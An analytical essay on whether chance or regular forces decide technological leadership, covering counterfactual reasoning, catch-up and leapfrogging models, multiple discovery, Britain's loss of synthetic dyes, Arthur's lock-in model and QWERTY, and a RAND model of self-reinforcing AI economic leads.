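**The imagined change is small.** If an engineer's flight had landed safely, little else about the world would need to differ. Doubling her country's research budget would probably have required a different government or a richer economy, either of which could have affected the race in other ways. The alternative must also have been reasonably likely. A programme that needed to win the lottery was not close to success, even though a winning ticket differs from a losing one by only a few digits.

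An accident decides who stays ahead only if no other cause would have had the same result. A crash might look like bad luck, but if a design fault caused it, another aircraft of the same type would probably have crashed soon afterwards. Nor does an accident decide the outcome if unrelated threats would probably have ended the lead soon anyway.

**The leader would otherwise have stayed ahead for a stated time.** The period must be stated because an accident may have been decisive over a year but not over a generation, or the reverse. The table shows how the accident's importance changes with the period for a leader that is 2σ ahead when an accident removes three-quarters of its lead, assuming that only luck moves the gap before and after.

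| Period after the accident | Chance of losing the lead without the accident | Chance of losing it with the accident | If lost, chance that the accident was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 62% | 93% |
| 4 years | 32% | 80% | 60% |
| 16 years | 62% | 90% | 31% |

The last column gives the chance that a leader who lost the lead would have kept it throughout the period if the accident had not happened. A rival that draws level within a year almost certainly does so because of the accident, but a leader caught within sixteen years would probably have been caught in that time anyway. Over the longer period, the accident would matter even less if there were a drift towards catch-up, and more if the drift widened the lead, because the leader would then have been likely to escape without the accident.

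### Why people misjudge what might have happened

All three tests require someone to judge the probability of events that did not occur. In 2001 Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock published experiments in which specialists thought alternative outcomes more probable after breaking them down into detailed scenarios. Someone who works out five ways a leader could have kept its lead may therefore become too confident that it nearly did. This is a serious problem for the contingency view, because its supporters make their case by describing such alternatives in detail.

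Psychologists call this effect unpacking. One explanation, which Denrell, Fang and Liu trace to Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, is that vivid details bring more associations to mind and so make an event seem more likely. Another is that people make random errors. If five outcomes each have a 20 percent chance, people can underestimate each by at most 20 points but can overestimate it by up to 80. Random errors can therefore raise the average estimate even if people have no general tendency to exaggerate.

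The two explanations predict different results for the median estimate, which a few very high guesses hardly affect. If errors alone were responsible, the median should be about right. When researchers reanalysed earlier studies using medians, the exaggeration became much smaller but did not disappear. Taking the median of several historians' estimates should therefore reduce the bias without removing it. It also helps to ask each historian for the probability of what actually happened, because if the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to more than 100 percent, at least one of them is too high.

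Defenders of contingency can reply that hindsight has the opposite effect. People who know how a race ended tend to think the result was more predictable than it was, so they underestimate the alternatives. A historian who spells out those alternatives may only be correcting that error. Music Lab offers some support for this reply. Salganik and colleagues point out that when people know more about each other's choices, they appear to agree more about which songs are good, so the hits seem predictable afterwards. Yet comparing the worlds shows that this knowledge makes the hits harder to predict. A historian of technology sees only one world, in which the winner's strengths are easy to find and the rivals that could have won are mostly forgotten.

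The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger in a given case. Forecasts made before the reversal avoid hindsight bias, but choosing only the one that came true would reintroduce it. Denrell, Fang and Liu warn that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may have poor judgement, because people who often make bold predictions are more likely to get one right. The forecasts of everyone following the race at the time would be better evidence than one person's correct warning.

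## The view that catch-up erodes leads whatever accidents occur

In 1700, output per person was about 50 percent higher in the Netherlands than in Britain. Britain was ahead by 1820, and the United States had overtaken Britain by 1950. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) takes these figures from the economist Angus Maddison and considers two explanations. The followers may simply have been lucky and the leaders unlucky, or a country's success at one stage of development may prevent it from leading the next.

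The catch-up view holds that regular forces wear down every lead that is not yet secure. Accidents can hasten or delay a reversal, but they rarely determine whether it happens. Suppose a lucky discovery doubles the 2σ lead in the earlier example, where drift narrows the lead over time. The rival then takes eight years on average to draw level instead of four, and its chance of doing so within four years falls from 67 to 23 percent. But its chance of doing so within sixteen years falls only from 98 to 92 percent. The argument holds only if the drift runs against the leader.

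### Copying narrows the gap

A follower can usually copy an invention for less than the leader spent developing it, because the follower knows it works and does not have to repeat the leader's failed attempts. It can read patents, take products apart and hire the leader's staff. Governments also steal technology, as the Soviet Union did through its atomic spies.

Copying alone rarely puts the follower in front, though, because it slows as the gap closes. Suppose the leader's research adds one unit of capability a year and the follower's adds 0.6, while the follower also copies 20 percent of the gap each year. The gap settles at two units, where copying makes up the 0.4-unit difference in yearly research. If a breakthrough widens the gap, half of the extra lead disappears in about three and a half years. The effect of an accident that sets the leader back fades equally fast, because the follower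 then has less to copy. In the pure random walk, each shock changes the gap permanently.

A leader that is being copied can still fall behind by chance. If shocks in this example typically move the gap by one unit a year, the follower will be ahead about 10 percent of the time, though not permanently. The follower can take a lasting lead only if its own progress becomes faster than the leader's.

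### Old equipment and established interests

The economist Thorstein Veblen gave one reason why catch-up might erode a lead in his book *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). Britain had industrialised first and still had older equipment, such as small railway wagons. Larger wagons were more efficient, but the sidings and loading equipment suited the small ones, so replacing the wagons alone was not worthwhile. Germany could build everything to the newer standard. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian, later argued that latecomers could industrialise in rapid spurts by borrowing modern techniques. Where they lacked conditions that Britain had enjoyed, they found substitutes, such as the investment banks that financed German industry.

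Old equipment doesn't necessarily make the leader's costs higher than a follower's. Suppose an old factory costs £10 per unit to run, while a new one would cost £7 per unit to run plus £4 per unit to build. The leader sensibly keeps the old factory, and a follower that builds the new one has better technology but higher costs. Veblen's argument is stronger if the parts of a system belong to different owners. Replacing all the parts might then benefit the country even though no single owner finds it worthwhile to start.

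People who profit from the existing technology may also block the next one. SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012) describes Cardwell's law, named after the British historian Donald Cardwell, as the claim that a society left on its own is technologically creative only for short periods. In *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1994) explains this pattern by arguing that groups that expect to lose from an innovation try to use the political system to suppress it. A successful technology creates many such groups, since it gives workers skills and owners assets that a new technology could make worthless. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* accepts that creativity needs some limits, but argues that resistance frequently causes societies to pass over favourable innovations.

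The law does not specify how long a "short" period is. Luck alone would end many leads quickly, so a series of brief national leads is not enough to show that resistance ended them. The qualification "left on its own" also matters, because a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to overrule the groups that oppose a new technology.

### The leapfrogging model

Brezis and colleagues proposed a mechanism that does not depend on foolish managers or political resistance. In their model, Britain and the United States have equal numbers of workers, who produce either food or manufactured goods. Food workers are equally productive in both countries. In manufacturing, productivity rises with experience, but each extra unit of experience adds less than the one before. Experience spreads among firms within a country but not between countries. They justify this assumption by arguing that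 people pass on much practical knowledge face to face.

Suppose consumers spend 60 percent of their income on manufactures and Britain is well ahead. Britain then makes all the manufactures and America grows all the food. British workers earn 60 percent of world income and American workers 40 percent, so British wages are 1.5 times American wages. Only Britain gains manufacturing experience, so its productivity advantage keeps growing, and its lead would be locked in if nothing else changed.

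A new technology then appears. It is better than the old one when experience with both is equal, but nobody has any experience with it yet. The table shows the position on its first day, using invented figures that satisfy the model's conditions.

| Producer | Wage | Output per worker | Labour cost of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, old method | 1.50 | 100 | 1.50 |
| Britain, new method | 1.50 | 80 | 1.88 |
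| America, old method | 1.00 | 50 | 2.00 |
| America, new method | 1.00 | 80 | 1.25 |

A British firm would raise its costs by switching, so it stays with the old method. An American firm using the new method can undercut any British firm because American wages are low. In general, the follower adopts the new method if the method's initial productivity, as a share of the leader's current productivity, is greater than the follower's wage as a share of the leader's. Here the shares are 80 percent and 67 percent.

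American competition immediately reduces Britain's wage advantage from 1.5 to 1.25, although at first only 10 percent of American workers move into manufacturing. The Americans learn quickly because their method is new, while the British have little left to learn about the old one. When American productivity passes 100, America specialises in manufacturing and its share of world output jumps from about 17 to 83 percent. Real industries would move between countries more gradually. If American productivity then exceeds 150, Britain makes only food. Britain is then the low-wage country, and another new technology could reverse the ranking again.

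In the model, British firms don't switch early even if they foresee this, because each firm's experience benefits the whole country and no firm gains by paying for the learning itself. Even a firm that expected all the others to switch would do better to wait until the new method had become cheaper. A well-informed government could get firms to switch by subsidising the new method.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for overtaking:

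- The leader's wages are much higher than the challenger's.
- The new technology initially looks unproductive to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use in the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive than the old.

They think the Dutch faced such a choice in the eighteenth century. Holland was already ahead in shipping, banking and trade, and had little reason to take up cotton spinning. England was poorer and had more to gain from it.

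The argument applies less directly to a single firm or laboratory that can keep what it learns to itself, because it can weigh early losses against later profits. Brezis and colleagues cite work by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who showed that an established monopolist would innovate ahead of its rivals if the results were certain. Jennifer Reinganum found that uncertainty could reverse this, because a monopolist may prefer to keep collecting its current profits. A firm can therefore lose its lead this way too, but the size of the wage gap doesn't determine whether it will.

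The 1993 paper also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States. On Maddison's figures, Japanese output per person rose from 18 percent of the American level in 1950 to 73 percent in 1979. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did not overtake the United States, and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, attributes this partly to the way Japan had caught up. Its car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, but about two-thirds of its industrial research went into improving processes, which was less useful when the frontier moved to software. Frey also credits American antitrust policy, which opened markets to newcomers by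 making IBM sell its products separately and breaking up the telephone company AT&T. Japan's experience is evidence that large gaps shrink, but also that a follower may stall before it takes the lead, and that a leader can help the next technology develop at home by opening its markets to new firms.

### Whether someone else would have made the discovery

A lucky discovery gives a lasting advantage only if rivals cannot make it themselves. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas name six men who claimed to have invented the electric railway (quoted in Kelly, 2010). They suggest that once railways and electric motors existed,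 somebody was bound to combine them.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people would make them independently. On this view, discoveries that only one person made need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them without knowing of his work.

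Merton still thought talented individuals mattered. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so replacing one may take many people. He also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If five teams each have a 20 percent chance of solving it within five years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. If a funding agency cuts four of them as wasteful duplication, the chance falls to 20 percent.

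The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that measure how often independent discovery happens, which a list of successes cannot show. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database, usually before publication, so the database records which teams were working on the same protein. About 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate. Formal disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02 percent among American patents.

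Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a missed discovery would stay missed. If others have a 2 to 3 percent chance of making it each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody does within twenty years. But important problems attract more researchers, which can raise the annual chance. If it is 10 percent, there is only a 12 percent chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years, and an even chance that someone makes it within about six and a half years. These estimates are rough because the annual chance may change as knowledge around the problem grows.

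The catch-up view therefore has good support for discoveries whose importance people can see in advance, but much less for those that seem minor until someone makes them, which Clancy considers the most fragile. The First World War and the Cold War also show how research can diverge when communities lose touch. After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides published on increasingly different subjects. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned, around 1990, that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems.

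Li, Lin and Wu (2025) defend Merton with much more data in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the work they built on, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same earlier work as multiple discoveries, such as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's reformulations of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The number of such papers per earlier work varied far more than it would if discoveries were independent random events, and a few works had many successors. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable in the right intellectual conditions, but that funding and collaboration shape how and when they come.

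Their test is looser than Merton's claim, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery. One of their examples is also doubtful. They treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had used some of Franklin's data.

Even if someone else would soon make a discovery that was missed, that person may not work for the leader's closest rival. The length of a lead depends on how soon the rival discovers the idea or learns of it from anyone else. Copying an idea is often quicker than discovering it independently, so the rate of independent discovery mainly indicates how long a leader could benefit from a well-kept secret.

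### Adoption can matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that people who study economic power pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. His doctoral thesis (Ding, 2021) contrasts two accounts of how a country might overtake the industrial leader. In the usual account, the country dominates a new, fast-growing industry and collects monopoly profits. In Ding's account, it spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many industries faster than its rivals do.

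*What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), a Stanford HAI interview, describes two cases. In the late eighteenth century Britain developed the puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports, and the main effect on growth came only from about 1815, as iron machinery and precision machining spread. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States gained the most from machine tools, although Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically and also built sophisticated tools. American manufacturers used machine tools in many industries to make standard, interchangeable parts.

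Ding attributes the difference largely to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers. Germany produced many, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links with industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 funded colleges that taught the mechanical arts, and the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades.

An accident to one inventor or laboratory matters much less on this account, because thousands of engineers and firms adopt the technology and their luck largely averages out. Ding suggests that a general-purpose technology may take about four decades to affect national productivity, which leaves time for other countries to adopt it. But he studies economic power, so his evidence does not show that leads in invention erode. A country could lose its economic lead while its laboratories remained the best in the world.

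The institutions behind American adoption also depended partly on chance. President Buchanan vetoed an earlier version of the Morrill Act in 1859. Abraham Lincoln signed the Act three years later, after secession had removed most of its Southern opponents from Congress. The shock of the Civil War may therefore have helped to set the drift.

### How Britain lost synthetic dyes

The synthetic dye industry began with an accident. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old student at the Royal College of Chemistry in London, tried to make quinine from a coal-tar chemical and produced a purple dye instead. Britain had plentiful coal tar and the world's largest textile industry to buy the dyes, and it was their leading producer in the early 1860s.

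Britain's lead in dyes did not last long. Rough estimates put Germany's share of world dye output at about half by the late 1870s and between 80 and 90 percent by 1913, when Britain was importing around four-fifths of the dyes it used. German dominance lasted until the First World War, when Allied governments seized German chemical patents.

Several of the regular forces helped Germany catch up. Until 1877 it had no national patent law, so its firms could copy British and French dyes fairly freely. Chemists also brought knowledge back from Britain. August Wilhelm Hofmann, the German chemist who had taught Perkin, returned home in 1865, and Heinrich Caro worked for a Manchester firm before joining the German company BASF. German universities trained far more chemists than British ones, and German firms hired them to search systematically for new dyes. BASF began selling synthetic indigo in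 1897, after about seventeen years of work.

Chance played a part in this history too, but different luck would probably not have saved the British lead. In 1869 Caro and two other German chemists applied for a British patent on synthetic alizarin, a red dye previously made from madder root, one day before Perkin applied for his. But Perkin and BASF agreed to divide the market, and his firm manufactured alizarin successfully before he sold the business in 1874. Britain also lost an exceptional teacher when Hofmann left. British firms might have kept their lead for longer if he had stayed, but Germany had many other organic chemists.

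The leapfrogging model only partly explains the case. The British leader developed the next dye at almost the same time as his rivals and began making it, rather than rejecting it because he was used to the old one. Experience with earlier dyes was also useful for later ones, which violates one of the model's conditions. The supply of trained chemists is a better explanation, just as the supply of trained people is in Ding's account of machine tools. The case also supports Ding's doubts about the importance of leading industries, since the United States became the leading economic power even though Germany dominated dyes, one of the most advanced industries of the period.

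The dye industry is a single case, chosen because its leader lost, so it cannot show that leaders generally lose. It was also young, like the markets that Golder and Tellis studied, which makes its rapid reversal a poor guide to established industries such as those Sutton studied.

### If the next technology arrives by chance

The leapfrogging model does not explain why a new technology arrives in one decade rather than another. A critic can therefore object that the catch-up view still relies on chance, now in the timing of the technology. Brezis and Krugman considered the same possibility when they later applied the model to cities. They wrote that urban decline might be no more than "entropy", in that something is bound to disrupt a city's success sooner or later.

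Supporters of the catch-up view can accept that the timing of technological change is random and still maintain that it tends to favour the follower. If accidents alone decided leadership, a new technology would be as likely to help the leader as the follower. In the model, the leader's high wages and long experience make it more likely to help the follower.

But the tilt toward the follower depends partly on luck. In the example above, American firms adopt the new method before British firms only if it starts at between 67 and 100 percent of British productivity. If it had started at 60 percent, American firms would not have adopted it either. At 110 percent, British firms would have switched at once, and America would have had no assured advantage. Nobody chose the starting level to suit the wage gap, so some major technologies will give the follower an opening and others will not.

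Suppose major new technologies arrive at random, once every thirty years on average, and half of them allow a follower to overtake. Reversals then come once every sixty years on average. A leader has a 61 percent chance of lasting thirty years and a 14 percent chance of lasting 120. Over a long enough period the leader almost certainly loses its place, as the catch-up view predicts, but nobody could predict when. If the leader needed only thirty years to secure its position, it would probably succeed before a reversal came.

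## The view that leads reinforce themselves until they are secure

Suppose cars reach an island all at once, and drivers may keep to either side of the road. Some keep left and some keep right until one side happens to become more common. New drivers then have a reason to join it, and soon everyone drives on that side. Arthur (1983) used this example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* to show that a trivial event, such as a dog running into the road, can settle a lasting outcome. If the dog had appeared a few years later, drivers would have kept to the side they were already using.

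According to the reinforcement view, a technological leader attracts customers, money and experience, which help it get further ahead. An accident can decide who benefits from this process while the gap is small, but an accident of the same size has little effect once the gap is large. A leader therefore needs luck to stay ahead only until its lead is secure.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

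In Arthur's model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated method. People arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology gives them the higher payoff, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A (Arthur calls them R-agents) and half prefer B (S-agents). Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from its use. The table gives the payoffs, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

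| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R (prefers A) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S (prefers B) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

R-agents naturally prefer A, so a_R is greater than b_R, and S-agents naturally prefer B, so b_S is greater than a_S. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds r to its payoff for an R-agent and s for an S-agent. An S-agent therefore chooses A once A is ahead by more than (b_S − a_S)/s adoptions, and an R-agent chooses B once B is ahead by more than (a_R − b_R)/r.

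Suppose each person's favourite of two technologies, A and B, is worth £19 more to them than the other before anyone has adopted either, and each adoption adds £2 to a technology's value for later adopters. If A is nine adoptions ahead, its lead is worth £18, so people who prefer B still choose B. If A is ten ahead, its lead is worth £20, and everyone chooses A. Every later adopter then adds to A's lead, so B cannot catch up. The same happens in reverse if B gets ten ahead.

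Between these two barriers, each arrival moves the gap up or down by one with equal probability, so the gap follows a random walk. The randomness comes from the order in which people arrive, not from their choices. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everyone's preferences and payoffs and is ignorant only of this order. The order is a matter of chance in the sense that it has nothing to do with the merits of the technologies.

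If A is four ahead, its chance of winning is the average of its chances at three ahead and five ahead, because the next adopter is equally likely to move the gap either way. The same is true at every point between the barriers, so A's chance must rise in a straight line from 0 at ten behind to 1 at ten ahead. At four ahead it is 14/20, or 70 percent. The leader therefore loses with probability (10 − 4)/20, or 30 percent. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix that analyses the model, gives this formula but mistakenly labels it as A's chance of winning.)

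The average wait for lock-in follows from a similar argument. The wait from any gap d is one adoption plus the average of the waits from the two neighbouring gaps, and the wait at the barriers is zero. This gives an average wait of 100 − d² adoptions, so from a lead of four, lock-in takes 84 more adoptions on average.

| Leader's margin | Chance that the leader loses | Average adoptions until lock-in |
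|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 4 | 30% | 84 |
| 8 | 10% | 36 |
| 9 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

In the random walk without barriers, every lead eventually ended. Here each arrival changes the leader's chance of winning by five percentage points until the gap reaches a barrier, after which arrivals have no effect. Four S-agents in a row would erase A's lead of four before lock-in, but after lock-in they would all choose A. Arthur expected a more gradual change if everyone's preferences differed, with more people switching as the lead grew.

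Lock-in also becomes harder to undo. When A is ten ahead, an S-agent gains only £1 by choosing A, so a £2 subsidy for B would lead that agent to choose B instead. After another hundred people have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed £201. Arthur warned that governments have little room for compromise in such markets, because a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one may drive out the dominant technology.

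### When luck can overcome a popular preference

The example assumes that the two technologies are equally popular. If 55 percent of people prefer A and the contest starts level, A wins 88 percent of the time. If B gets four ahead by luck, A still has a 71 percent chance. If preferences are strong enough that people switch only at a gap of twenty, A's chance from a level start rises to 98 percent. Luck therefore matters most when lock-in comes early, because a longer contest gives the more popular technology time to recover from a bad start, much as the best songs did in the Music Lab experiments.

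Lock-in doesn't always happen. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, the effect of early luck fades and the rivals share the market. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Two technologies can also coexist if their gains from wider adoption level off. But Arthur (1989) observed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can strengthen lock-in, because people may choose the technology they expect others to choose.

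Cars may be a case of early luck. In the 1890s, steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power them. According to Arthur, petrol gained its decisive advantage in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional car engine and cost no more to fuel. Arthur advises caution about such claims, since steam never had the decades of development that petrol had.

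A locked-in technology doesn't necessarily give its makers a secure lead. Arthur assumes that anyone can use either technology and that nobody owns or promotes them. Petrol-car makers still had to compete with one another after petrol won out over steam. A firm or country can lock in its own lead only if it keeps most of the benefit of being ahead.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Sholes designed the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop his typewriter from jamming, and the Remington sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of his typewriters. Typewriters soon changed so that this jamming problem no longer mattered, but the keyboard survived. Paul David argued that it won largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a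 reason to learn QWERTY. On David's account, these habits later kept out the Dvorak keyboard, a design from the 1930s that experiments had shown to be much faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this account in 1990. As Puffert explains, they showed that the experiments David relied on were dubious. Other studies put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, too little to repay the cost of retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also rejected a popular story that QWERTY owed its success to one typing contest, because typists using other keyboards had also won well-known contests. They argued that manufacturers competed vigorously and could have trained typists for their own keyboards if those had been better.

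Puffert, who mostly sides with David, replies that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the claim about typing schools. They showed that manufacturers could have offered training but not that they did. David had also given the contest a smaller role, as a demonstration that touch typing worked. But Puffert accepts that David's own evidence now looks inconclusive. He cites an estimate by Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives.

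Much of this dispute is about how good QWERTY is, which doesn't settle whether it won by luck. Chance might have decided the same contest between two equally good keyboards. Neither side provided the important evidence, which is how many early typists learned at independent schools rather than from manufacturers.

Railway gauges show the influence of an early accident more clearly. Puffert reports that George Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Many of the first modern railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America copied that line. Giving the contract to Stephenson's rivals could therefore have changed the gauge across much of the world. The same decision would have mattered far less once regional networks had grown. Spain has kept a gauge that differs from France's partly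 because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

### Whether foresight prevents costly lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis also made a general argument against costly lock-in. They started from another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Everyone chooses A because it is worth more at the start, although B would have been worth more in the long run.

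Someone who owned B and foresaw this could profit by preventing it. The owner would have to pay the first adopter 6 to choose B, and less to each one after that, until B was worth 10 without a subsidy. Attracting the first twenty people would cost 63 in total. The owner could then charge later adopters for the extra value and recover the full 63 by the forty-first adopter. If thirty people had already chosen A, the initial cost would be about 140. A rival with money and foresight can still overturn an early lead, but waiting makes it more expensive.

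Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody has demonstrated a costly lock-in that people could have foreseen and would have found worth preventing. Puffert replies that in most of the cases that interest economists such as David, people could not foresee which option would turn out better. The inventors and railway builders who made the early decisions were not ignoring an obvious profit.

The small British railway wagons that Veblen described are a harder case for the critics. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Scott that modern wagons, under the railways' own control, would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. But mines owned many of the old wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them or to compensate the owners. The lock-in therefore depended on institutions as well as machines, and the wagons disappeared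 only after the government nationalised the railways and mines following the Second World War. Liebowitz and Margolis could still object that changing the rules earlier might have cost more than it saved, since Scott did not estimate that cost.

Strategy and early luck can also work together. In the contest between two video recording systems in the 1970s and 1980s, JVC shared its VHS system with several large manufacturers, while Sony launched Betamax without major partners. JVC also chose a longer playing time, whereas early Betamax cassettes could not hold a whole game of American football. Arthur attributed VHS's victory to film rental, because shops stocked more titles for the system with more users. Later research found that rental became important only after VHS had taken a strong lead, although it helps to explain why Sony eventually gave up. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that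 VHS won because it suited customers better. If so, luck mattered less to its success than in Arthur's model, but the increasing returns that followed still made the result harder to reverse.

### When a country's own lead feeds itself

Sytsma's RAND model concerns competing economies, each of which keeps much of the benefit of its own progress in AI. It tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: *x*, in the quality of their technology; *z*, in how widely they use AI; and *h*, in computing hardware. All are logarithms, so a given change in a gap stands for the same percentage change in the leader's advantage, whatever its size. After simplifying the notation, the equations are:

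dx/dt = φ + λₓx + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ_h·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are temporary advantages that create the initial lead. Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes by itself. A negative value means that copying and investment by the follower close the gap. In the first equation, β measures how much an economy learns from using AI. In the second, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The term with τ slows the leader when it lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to use. In the third equation, *y* is the gap in income, and μ measures how much of a higher income goes into hardware.

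If hardware is plentiful and both λₓ and λ_z are negative, the lead reinforces itself when

βρ > λₓλ_z.

The left side measures the strength of the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology encourages wider use, and the right side measures the strength of catch-up. Suppose catch-up alone would close the gaps in technology and use at 20 percent a year each, so that the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and an equal lead in technology and use shrinks at 10 percent a year. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the same lead grows at 10 percent a year, even though the follower is copying the leader.

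A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily stop a lead from reinforcing itself. The leader can spend its higher income on more computing, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. When hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly to productivity, the lead grows if βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ), provided the λ terms are negative enough to prevent either gap from growing on its own. A lead can also grow if λₓ is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma treats this as a form of "intelligence explosion".

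His equations leave out chance, but it is easy to add. Suppose random shocks of typical size σ hit the gap every year, and the gap starts at 2σ and grows at 10 percent a year. Unlike the constant drift considered earlier, this growth depends on the size of the gap, so the leader gains more each year as the gap widens. The table shows the chance that the rival ever draws level, and how much that chance changes if an accident sets the leader back by 1σ.

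| When the accident happens | Leader's gap beforehand | Chance without the accident | Chance with the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2σ | 37% | 65% |
| After ten years of average luck | 5.4σ | 1.5% | 5% |

The accident raises the leader's risk by 28 percentage points at the start but by only about three after ten years. If the rival draws level, it ends up ahead for good half the time, because the feedback then works in its favour. An early accident can therefore decide who benefits from reinforcement. But this depends on later shocks being no larger than early ones. A war or breakthrough that moved the gap by 6σ could still overturn the lead after ten years.

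### What the RAND simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had an outside advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. These periods are not how many months ahead the leader was. With the largest assumed advantages, 24 months could leave the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's. Sytsma also compared economies where investment adjusts quickly to productivity differences ("fast capital") with economies where it adjusts slowly. The table shows some of his results after twenty years.

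| Head start | Capital | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to widen but stays below a hundredfold | Income gap reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. This follows from the form of the equations, in which the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows. A larger initial lead only means that the feedback acts on a larger gap. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a lead has to reach a certain size before it locks in.

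The percentages are shares of the assumed ranges, not forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the simulations were run on the assumption that better AI speeds up its own improvement. These account for 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without that assumption, the gap tended to close in more than half and reached a hundredfold in only 82, or about 5 percent.

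The upper limit of 0.50 has no historical precedent. Sytsma reached it by assuming that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for general technology, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the resulting advantage. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.21. With values spread evenly over this smaller range, AI would accelerate its own progress in about 41 percent of simulations. The share of extreme outcomes would then probably be much lower, even though the competitors' actual position would be the same.

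Sytsma says a leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback tends to widen its lead and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in a relevant period. But in the simulations where the gap widened without reaching a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after twenty years. A lead of that size could be growing and still be small enough for an ordinary shock to erase.

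The definition also sets aside large outside shocks, and the model treats innovation as predictable. Sytsma's results therefore show how feedback could make a lead grow, but they cannot show that chance stops mattering. He acknowledges that a breakthrough could make capabilities jump and that a decisive advantage is not necessarily permanent. He also notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, a gap that would otherwise widen without limit would settle at a large but finite size.

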